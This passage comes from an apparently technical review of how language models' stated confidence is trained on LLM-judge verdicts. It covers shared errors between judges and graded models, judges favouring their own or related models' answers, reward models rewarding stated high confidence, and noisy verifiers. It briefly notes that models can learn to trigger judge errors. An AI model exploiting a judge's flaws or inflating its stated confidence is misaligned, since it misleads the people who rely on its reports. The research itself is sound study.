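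After allowing for accuracy and the other recorded features, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, recorded only for Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. On HELM, the fitted model predicts about 13.5 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy than when both are average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points. Choosing a judge from another developer therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors, and choosing a more accurate judge can increase it.

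Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. On two sets of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

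A more accurate judge still makes fewer mistakes in total, but the danger is that a larger share of them are mistakes the answering model also makes.

#### Different designs, same errors

Those leaderboards cover models from 2025 or earlier. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested five newer systems. Two were decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities over a fixed set of permitted answers and write no text. The other three were LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reason before they answer. All five applied the same written criteria to texts that people had already rated, giving 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion.

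The researchers selected 84 of the most confident errors from each decision model, Jev and the Decider, taking 12 from each of seven sets with graded ratings. The LLM judges gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases. If the errors were unrelated, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that rating to other texts with the same criterion and human label. The judges matched the Decider's wrong rating in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the judges' three developers repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

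Some of these "errors" may be disputable. Among texts rated by several people, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, which would make every AI judge err in the same direction. The Decider's errors may also come from its training data, some of which another GPT-5.6 model labelled.

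The comparison is between judges, not between a judge and the model it grades, but it still weakens the case for trusting a verdict when a second judge of a different design confirms it. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that pooling the judges' verdicts didn't reliably beat the best single judge.

### How shared mistakes raise a score

Suppose one of the two models that are each right on 80 of 100 questions judges the other without a reference answer, by solving each question itself and accepting any answer that matches its own. It passes 81 answers when 80 are correct, so its estimate of the other model's accuracy is almost perfect. But it accepts 9 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, giving a false-acceptance rate of 45% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. If the models' errors were unrelated, these rates would be about 7% and 20%. Shared mistakes make the judge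 more lenient on the questions the answering model gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test on the leaderboards, using the most accurate model from each developer or architecture as the judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate ones, because it marks a correct answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself. Some judges overrated models from their own developer by especially wide margins.

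Real judges read an answer before deciding, which could help them notice a mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing reference answers. They measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. If the two models were about as accurate on the free-text questions, confidence trained on these verdicts would be too high by an average of about 30 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

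Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. (In separate experiments, strong models also gained less from a weaker model's labels when the two made similar mistakes.)

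### Favouritism or a deserved high score?

A judge and the model it grades are most alike when they are the same model. Many studies have reported self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, but a good model should often prefer its own answers because they are better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models judge one another and found that GLM-4-Flash rated its own answers 90% above the other judges' average, while GPT-4o rated its own 38% below. These gaps show that the judges disagree, but not which ratings were undeserved, because the other judges' average may also be wrong.

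*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers instead. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own answers was mostly justified. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was right and the model chose its own, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

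However, when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it to the correct answer in 86% of mathematics cases and 73% of factual ones. Both results can hold because the model was rarely the one that was wrong. Judges that were better at the tasks generally showed more of this harmful preference when they did err, though the link was weak in programming. Chen and colleagues reduced the preference by having the judges reason at length before deciding.

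#### The critics' reply

A judge that answered a question wrongly may be unable to recognise the right answer, and so might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. They counted a judge as favouring itself only to the extent that it chose its own answer more often than the replacement.

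Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, so most of the apparent favouritism disappeared. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being better, just 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it preferred its own inferior ones less than it preferred other models'. Some larger models showed real favouritism. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, 19.3 points above the control, and Llama-3.3-70B gave its own 65.4%, 23.3 points above. These two results rest on only 50 and 58 questions, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either.

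The control is a good test of favouritism, but passing it doesn't make a judge's verdicts safe to use as confidence targets. Accepting a wrong answer raises the target by the same amount whether the judge misses the error or favours the answer because it wrote it. The control also removes shared misconceptions from the measured bias. If another model gives the same wrong answer as the judge, and the judge marks that answer as correct, it will favour the answer in both comparisons and the difference will be zero. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a check using only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and their conclusions didn't change.

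A developer can avoid a judge's bias towards its own answers by having a different model judge them, but the new judge won't catch mistakes that both models make.

A new judge can also favour an answer for its style. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges overrate text they can easily predict, even when another model wrote it. Such text includes a judge's own writing and the writing of any model that has learned to imitate it.

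### When the judge's relatives wrote the training data

Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a smaller "student" model, then use the same strong model to judge the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied how this inflates the student's scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of responses. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

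Their preference leakage score compares how two judges rate the same students. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini picks that student in 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. The score averages this excess over both judges, each with its own student. It was 23.6% for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

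| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most troubling in practice because the judge's influence passed through an intermediate model with almost no loss. A developer who trains on text from an open model may not know which larger model that text imitates.

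Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen ones). Those judges may still have been unfair, because the score measures only differences between two judges and would also be near zero if both judges favoured the same features of both students.

Another test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human preferences, using responses from models trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. This is better evidence of an undeserved advantage, although people's preferences can also depend on style.

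Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges could barely recognise their own students' responses, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic habits while keeping the content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

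Preference leakage therefore threatens quality ratings and other scores for open-ended writing more than it threatens yes/no verdicts on short facts. If a developer used such ratings as confidence targets, the student would learn to be more confident in answers written in its teacher's style. Its general training makes nearly all its answers resemble that style, so its confidence could be inflated for almost everything it writes.

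### What a reference answer changes

Giving the judge a reference answer should stop its verdicts from depending on beliefs it shares with the model it grades. In the example with 30 wrong answers, if a correct reference cut the judge's false-acceptance rate for the misconceptions from 50% to 5%, the confidence target for them would also fall to 5%.

This works only if the judge follows the reference even when the judge disagrees with it. When Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers, they also measured how often a judge accepted an answer that fitted its own knowledge but contradicted the reference. With plausible but false reference answers to science questions, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 59% of such answers, GPT-4o 6% and GPT-5 4%. Some of this was a general failure to apply the reference, since Qwen-2.5-72B still accepted 31% of answers that didn't match the original, correct references,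 compared with 1% for both GPT models.

In those tests the judge was right and the reference wrong, whereas with a shared misconception the judge is wrong and the reference right. Another part of the study comes closer to that case. The researchers selected questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and had the judge grade once with each answer as the reference. Its accuracy was nearly the same both times, so a correct reference that contradicted the judge's own answer seems to have caused little trouble.

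Many of those answers may have been guesses, however, and a judge may be more likely to override the reference when it holds a firm misconception. Judges overrode the reference more often on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, which suggests that firmer knowledge is harder to displace. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 49 points to 34 on science questions with random replacements.

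*Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when grading against a reference. It suggests that stronger models may make the problem worse, based on how GPT-5.2 behaved on other tasks where supplied text conflicts with memory. Lee and colleagues tested grading directly and found that GPT-5 followed the reference much more closely than GPT-4o did, so their result is the better guide here.

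Even a judge that follows the reference answer exactly will repeat any mistakes in it. If a language model wrote the reference, it may share the graded model's misconception, and the judge will then mark the mistaken answer correct. A reference may also cover only part of a long answer, leaving the judge to assess the remaining claims from its own knowledge.

Retrieved documents can help a judge that has no reference answer, but it has to decide which passages are relevant and reliable, and whether they settle the question. In *LoVEC*, a copy of the answering model checked facts during reinforcement learning, and search results were its main source of independent knowledge. If those results repeated a popular misconception or didn't mention the claim, the copy would probably accept the same falsehood the answering model had just written.

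## Does the trained confidence follow the judge or the truth?

According to the formula for an ideal learner, a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to report how often the judge accepts answers of the same kind. Only an experiment can show whether real models do this.

One model writes a fixed set of answers, and two different judges mark them. Researchers train a separate copy of the model on each judge's verdicts and a third copy on human-checked labels, which shows how well calibrated the model can become when the labels are right. People then check a fresh set of answers, and the researchers compare each copy's confidence with the human verdicts. The training answers have to stay fixed because otherwise changing the judge could change both the answers and their labels.

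Better still, researchers could plant the error by taking human-checked labels and marking as correct some of the wrong answers that cite a study. Suppose 20% of the answers that cite a study are correct, and the altered labels mark 42% of them as correct. If the copy of the model trained on the altered labels gives such answers about 42% confidence, and the copy trained on the human labels gives them about 20%, the confidence has followed the judge. With 400 human-checked answers of this kind, the sampling error in the true share would be only about 2 percentage points, so the test needn't be expensive.

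None of the studies described here runs this experiment in full, though several run part of it.

### Changing who rates the sentences

In *LoVEC*, where models give a confidence rating after every sentence, Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker judge. They trained Llama-3-8B once on GPT-4o's ratings and once on those of a frozen copy of itself. Both judges saw search results. The table shows how well the trained models then rated the sentences of a fixed text. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest of the three methods, trains the model to reproduce a text together with its ratings.

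| Training method | Source of the ratings | ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4o | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Copy of itself | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| DPO | GPT-4o | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| DPO | Copy of itself | 0.098 | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Copy of itself | 0.025 | 0.57 |

The table compares every row with GPT-4o's ratings. With DPO, the model that learned from GPT-4o ended up closer to those ratings. This could happen because confidence follows the judge or because GPT-4o's ratings are more accurate, and the table can't show which.

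Supervised fine-tuning gave the opposite result, with a lower ECE after training on the weaker judge's ratings. Two faults may have offset each other. A fine-tuned model that always writes its most likely number reports the most common rating, not the average one, and this is too high if most sentences get a 10. Zhang and colleagues found severe overconfidence after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's ratings. If the weaker judge gave fewer 10s, its ratings would have lowered the model's confidence and hidden part of this overconfidence. This is a guess, but it fits the rank correlations, which show that the weaker judge's ratings did not improve the order of the sentences.

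The GRPO model, which had a copy of itself as its judge, came closest to GPT-4o. This suggests that a weak judge can work well, but the model had already learned the format through fine-tuning on GPT-4o's ratings. With only the copy supplying ratings, its ECE then fell from 0.152 to 0.094 after 1,500 training steps and to 0.025 after 5,667, so most of the correction came from the copy's ratings. GRPO no longer led when the models wrote the text themselves. Its ECE was then 0.082, compared with 0.078 for DPO on the copy's ratings and 0.054 for DPO on GPT-4o's.

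The original model's ECE was already low, at 0.060, but its confidence said almost nothing about which sentences were accurate, much like Model C's in the table of ten answers. DPO on the copy's ratings raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.09 to 0.58, but also raised the ECE to 0.098. Training on either judge's ratings made the model about equally good at ranking sentences by accuracy, and the results differed mainly in how high the confidence was overall. An imperfect judge with fairly constant error rates would have this effect.

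Zhang and colleagues already have most of what they would need to go further. They have the human ratings they used to check GPT-4o, and a model can add confidences to any fixed text. They could have all the trained models rate the sentences that people rated, then compare the models' confidences with the human ratings.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

An experiment on reward models comes closer to the decisive test. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked why chatbots trained on human preferences state such high confidence. They first compared two chatbots before and after this training on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Both chatbots stated a range of confidence levels before the training and mostly used the top of the scale afterward.

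Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward models were responsible. To test this, they took pairs of responses from RewardBench, one better than the other, and added a line stating a confidence out of 10. The number was random, from 7 to 10 in the high condition and from 0 to 3 in the low one, so it carried no information about quality.

The reward models consistently scored a response higher when it came with a high confidence number than when the same response came with a low one. This is reasonable for good responses, but they did the same for bad ones. When the better response had the low number and the worse one had the high number, the models picked the worse response much more often than without the numbers. This happened in both ArmoRM, a reward model built for reinforcement learning, and a chatbot trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a score for each response.

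This bias could explain why the chatbots had become so confident, but preference training changes many other things too.

#### Two reward models, one answering model

The main experiment by Leng and colleagues isolates the cause better. They trained Llama3-8B with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 20,480 prompts, some of which asked the model to state its confidence. Two runs used the same prompts, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a corrected one, a method they called PPO-M.

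To correct the reward model, they trained it further on preferred and rejected responses with random high and low confidences attached. The added penalty is

−log σ(*R*(preferred, high) − *R*(preferred, low)) − log σ(*R*(rejected, low) − *R*(rejected, high)),

where *R* is the reward model's score. The penalty is small when a high number helps a preferred response and hurts a rejected one.

The next table shows the results for answers given without step-by-step reasoning and scored with answer keys. Accuracy plus ECE indicates the average confidence, as it did for the judges on JudgeBench.

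| Question set | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: ECE | Ordinary: sum | Corrected: accuracy | Corrected: ECE | Corrected: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.4% | 0.096 | 100% | 89.8% | 0.027 | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5% | 0.222 | 100% | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% |
| Object counting | 50.3% | 0.497 | 100% | 50.5% | 0.479 | 98% |
| Professional knowledge | 50.1% | 0.495 | 100% | 50.2% | 0.385 | 89% |
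| TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 0.548 | 99% | 47.0% | 0.399 | 87% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 10.5% | 0.895 | 100% | 11.9% | 0.839 | 96% |

With the ordinary reward model, the sum was 99% or 100% on every set, although accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance. The answering model had evidently learned to claim complete certainty almost every time, because the reward model gave higher scores to higher stated confidence.

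A further run supports this explanation. When the prompts didn't ask for a confidence, preference training left the average ECE at 0.41, slightly below the 0.43 before training. The average rose to 0.46 only when the prompts asked for a confidence and the ordinary reward model scored it.

Leng and colleagues came closest to running the decisive experiment. They measured an error in the judge, reduced it, kept the rest of the training the same, and scored the model's confidence against an independent standard. The confidence followed the judge's error. But that error was a preference for high stated confidence itself, and the reward did not penalise a wrong number. Under a proper scoring rule, a model can't gain by writing "100%" unless the judge also accepts the answer. The experiment therefore showed that a model learns a judge's preference for high confidence, but it did not test how far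 wrongly accepted answers raise confidence.

#### How far the corrections go

The corrected reward model lowered the answering model's ECE on all six sets, to an average of 0.37, but the answering model stayed badly overconfident on the harder ones. This is partly because the penalty compares only very high confidence numbers with very low ones, so it does not teach the reward model which number suits a middling answer. Suppose people prefer responses of some kind 60% of the time. The penalty is lowest when the high-confidence version of such a response scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the low-confidence version. The answering model then gets more reward for claiming high confidence and has no incentive to report 60%. The labels also record preferences rather than correctness.

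The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before scoring, so the reward model can't react to it. It then compares the score *r* with a running average *r̄* of recent scores and pays

*r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*c* − ½),

where *c* is the confidence between 0 and 1. As with CONQORD, this is a straight line in the confidence, so the best report is 1 for a response that scores above average and 0 for one below. At a confidence of 0 the payment is always exactly *r̄*. A terrible response and a mediocre one therefore earn the same once the model gives them no confidence.

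PPO-C nevertheless had the lowest average ECE, 0.33. The sum of accuracy and ECE was between 79% and 95%, so much of the improvement came from a lower general level of confidence. When a model's confidence starts near 100% on everything, almost any reduction lowers ECE. Both methods also lowered ECE for a second model, Mistral-7B, and neither did much harm to conversational ability. On MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10, Llama3-8B scored 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, compared with 8.00 after ordinary preference training.

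Leng and colleagues extended the corrected penalty to DPO. Two methods from 2025, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, avoid the problem by comparing the model's stated confidence with a verdict on its answer. Newer reward models may also have less of this bias. Zhou and colleagues found that assertive wording rarely swayed the Skywork reward model they tested, although such wording is not the same as a stated "10 out of 10".

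### Students that take over a teacher's preferences

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used almost the right design for this question, but they trained a judge to pick the better of two responses rather than to state a confidence. They trained the same small model, Mistral-7B, on labels from two teachers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tested it on labels from neither.

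On ordinary comparisons labelled by people, GPT-4 was the better teacher. Its student chose correctly in 70.0% of MT-Bench pairs and 58.3% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on responses, while GPT-3.5's student scored 69.5% and 56.5%. The order reversed on a set of trick pairs, in which GPT-4 had written the worse response with a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error, and another model had written the better one. GPT-4's student was right in only 18.2% of these pairs, compared with 26.9% for GPT-3.5's student and 32.2% for Mistral-7B without this training. A developer who chose the teacher by its agreement with people would therefore have got the student that did worse on the trick pairs.

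Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's preference for its own responses. Their test can't fully distinguish this from a preference for polished text, because GPT-4 wrote all the flawed responses. Training on GPT-3.5's labels also lowered accuracy.

The students learned from written explanations as well as labels, whereas confidence training on yes/no verdicts uses only labels. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with only the examples on which both teachers gave the same label. The gap between the students shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0 on one training set and grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on the other. The explanations clearly passed on some of the preference, but it is unclear whether the labels alone passed on much of it. The result is therefore weaker evidence for confidence trained on bare verdicts than it first appears.

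### Noisy verdicts often do little harm to accuracy

Some reinforcement learning experiments seem to show that a judge's errors hardly matter. They use tasks where a program can check the answers, so researchers can corrupt the verdicts by a known amount.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Each program faced three tests, and the score is roughly the share of tests passed. With correct verdicts, the score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in training. The researchers then reversed all the results for randomly chosen problems, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. With 20% of the verdicts reversed, the final score stayed within one point of 0.890, and with 30% it was two points lower. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% runs from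 a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The effect of wrong verdicts depended on whether they were grouped by problem. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same problem, so flipping all their verdicts reverses the comparison. If this happens to one group in five, training still pushes the model in the right direction on average, at 60% of the normal strength. Flipping the verdicts on single attempts instead scrambles the comparison within a group. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups flipped and 0.864 when single attempts did, compared with 0.900 for correct verdicts.

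Plesner and colleagues also used language models as judges, which predicted the test results without running the code. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the result with correct verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at only 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the marks the judge gave kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge.

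*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which the result of such training depends on the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts (*b* − *a* in the ideal-learner formula). If the difference is positive, the trained model improves until every answer is right, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. If it is zero, the trained model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the trained model gets worse.

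Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B found an effect in the same direction. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a set of Python problems on the first attempt. After training with a judge that accepted 20% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of correct ones, it solved 18.6%, compared with 20.8% after training with a perfect judge. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so we don't know whether the run with the imperfect judge would have caught up.

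Other studies have found that noisy verdicts do serious damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace most of the disagreement to the kind of error. Random errors mainly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at a random error rate of 30%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse, and can stop progress or destroy what the model had learned.

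Shared mistakes fall between these cases. One study in the survey replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A method for correcting random errors did not help, even when given the true error rate.

These tests leave out a judge's persistent blind spots, which matter most for confidence. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem, so the model had no pattern of errors to learn. They state that their noise does not represent a judge with such blind spots.

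### Why confidence is less tolerant than accuracy

A judge only has to score correct answers higher than wrong ones on average to improve a model's answers. Calibrating the model's confidence requires the judge to accept the right share of answers, which is much harder.

Suppose one judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, while another accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones. In a group of attempts that are half correct, the average reward is 0.6 under the first judge and 0.3 under the second. GRPO subtracts this average, so under either judge a correct answer is worth +0.3 on average and a wrong one −0.3. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the updates but not their direction, so both judges train the model to prefer the same answers. But they train different levels of confidence. For answers with an even chance of being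 correct, an ideal learner reports 60% under the first judge and 30% under the second.

Gupta and Joshi make the first half of this point in general form. They write the expected reward as *a* + (*b* − *a*) × correctness, and note that subtracting the group average removes *a*. No group average is subtracted from a stated probability, so it still includes *a*.

The conditions that Rad and colleagues tested show how much the two effects can differ. The next table gives the measured share of problems solved. Its last two columns are calculated by applying the ideal-learner formula to answers that are 20% and 90% likely to be correct.

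| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved | Learned confidence, truth 20% | Learned confidence, truth 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 20% | 90% |
| 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 34% | 83% |
| 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 6% | 27% |
| 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 76% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.2% | 58% | 51% |

The third and fourth judges have the same difference *b* − *a*, and the models trained on their verdicts solved similar numbers of problems. Yet for an answer with a 20% chance of being correct, training on one judge's verdicts would produce a confidence of 6%, and training on the other's would produce 76%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that both judges are mediocre and work about equally well.

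The same applies to the result of Plesner and colleagues. Reversing 20% of the verdicts lowered accuracy by less than a point, but by the formula it would turn a true 95% chance of being correct into a trained confidence of 77%, preserving only the ranking of the answers.

The judge's error rates may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. If an answering model improves in the same way while it trains, its confidence target for wrong answers rises too. Reinforcement learning might still improve the answers if the judge accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones. These results come from outside training, so nobody has yet observed this effect on a model's confidence as it trains.

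Little of this work could have detected a calibration problem. Plesner et al. and Rad et al. measured how often programs pass, and the survey compares results by accuracy and reward. Gupta and Joshi's list of what future studies should report includes the judge's error rates at the start and end of training but omits the trained model's calibration.

### Learning from a weaker labeller

Work on weak-to-strong generalization shows that a strong student can outperform a weak teacher, which gives some hope that a model's trained confidence could track the truth better than its judge does. A model can even improve with labels it makes itself. In one method that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as the reference. This method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a hard mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

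At the start of that training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because wrong answers vary. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, two of them give 12, and the other six each give a different answer. Then 12 becomes the reference because it is the most common answer, so the two attempts that gave it are wrongly rewarded and the other six correctly get no reward.

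A few such errors matter little for accuracy, but they are especially harmful when training confidence, because the only wrong answer this method ever accepts is the one the model gives most often. Training on these verdicts would raise the model's confidence in its most common mistake. An error rate of 8% would not reveal this, just as a low false-acceptance rate can hide a shared misconception.

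The benefit may also not last. In a longer run of a similar method, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. The model became more confident in its majority answers as they became less accurate. In one of the surveyed studies, outside labels for a well-chosen 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse, but the same number of labels for random problems did not.

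### Is the model learning about itself at all?

There is reason to doubt that trained confidence depends on any private information the model has about its own reliability. If it did, that information might protect the model's confidence from a bad judge, because confidence could drop for guesses even where the judge was lenient.

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained to estimate whether its own answers were correct could do the same for other models' answers. In an experiment in *Generalized Correctness Models*, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an exam question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures alone are weak evidence, since Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly and always predicting "correct" would do as well.

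The version with the answers visible is more convincing. In that version, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. This is probably because Qwen knows more of the material, with an accuracy of 83.5% on these exams, and that knowledge helped it more than having written the answers helped Llama.

The study then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight different models. This general predictor beat eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers, by an average of 2.2 points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC. For Gemma3-27B, the general predictor had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for the predictor trained only on that model's answers, and an ECE of 0.029. It also worked for Qwen3-32B, whose answers were not in its training data, with an ECE of 0.029 compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own probabilities.

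These results show that well-calibrated confidence can come almost entirely from the question, the answer and a record of past verdicts, all of which an outsider can observe. They don't prove that models lack self-knowledge, because the overlap between models could be hiding it, as *Masked by Consensus* argues.

The study found that the phrasing of an answer contributed substantially to the predictions, beyond the option that the model had chosen. Phrasing can be a legitimate clue, because a model may write differently when it is unsure, but it can also sway judges. In this study the judge saw the correct answers, which probably kept its verdicts close to the truth. If a judge had no reference answers and favoured fluent prose, the same training could make a model more confident in fluent answers whether or not they were correct, and the verdicts would not reveal the error.

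If one lenient judge had graded the answers of all eight models, a general predictor trained on those grades could also give inflated confidence to any model that used it, including models the judge had never graded.

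## Why can a test miss the problem?

The easiest way to test a model whose confidence was trained on a judge's verdicts is to have the same judge mark some new answers. A model can pass this test perfectly even though its confidence is badly wrong.

### A perfect score from the same judge

The judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the model's answers come in three equally common kinds: certain to be wrong, equally likely to be right or wrong, and certain to be right.

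| True probability | Learned confidence | Share the judge accepts | Gap according to the judge | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **ECE** | | | **0** | **0.17** |

The judge accepts exactly the share of answers that the model predicts, so the measured ECE is 0. The real ECE is about 0.17.

The same test would penalise a model that reported the true probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100%. Its real ECE would be 0, but measured against the judge's verdicts it would be 0.17. The Brier score fails in the same way. With those verdicts, the distorted model scores 0.18 and the accurate one 0.22, when the real scores are 0.12 and 0.08. A developer who used the judge's verdicts to compare the two models would choose the wrong one on either measure.

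More verdicts can't remove this bias from either training or testing, and even a different judge may not help. ECE depends only on the share of answers accepted at each confidence level, so a second judge that made completely different mistakes just as often as the first would also give an ECE of 0. A stricter judge that accepted 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones would give an ECE of 0.11, revealing part of the problem.

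### When errors blur a ranking and when they change it

AUROC looks safer because it compares the models fairly. The distorted model and the accurate one rank the answers identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.78 when measured against the judge's verdicts. The correct value for both is 0.94.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out when such comparisons stay fair. They compare confidence measures, meaning different ways of getting a confidence from a model. Suppose that among correct answers the judge's errors have nothing to do with the confidence, and that the same holds among wrong answers. Their formula then simplifies to the linear relation that Menon and colleagues also proved:

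measured AUROC − ½ = (*u* + *v* − 1) × (true AUROC − ½),

where *u* is the share of accepted answers that are correct and *v* is the share of rejected answers that are wrong. In the example *u* is 0.75 and *v* is 0.875, so the lead over chance shrinks from 0.44 to 0.28. Neither *u* nor *v* depends on the confidence measure. All measures therefore shrink by the same factor, and with enough test answers they stay in the right order as long as that factor is positive.

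This protection disappears when the judge's errors are related to the confidence. Suppose two measures rate the same ten answers, five of them correct. One of the wrong answers repeats a popular misconception and another contains a wrong date. Measure A gives the misconception the highest confidence and the wrong date the lowest, while Measure B does the reverse. Both rank the five correct answers above the other three wrong ones. One judge accepts the misconception, another accepts the answer with the wrong date, and neither makes any other mistake.

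| | True AUROC | AUROC, judge who believes the misconception | AUROC, judge who overlooks the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
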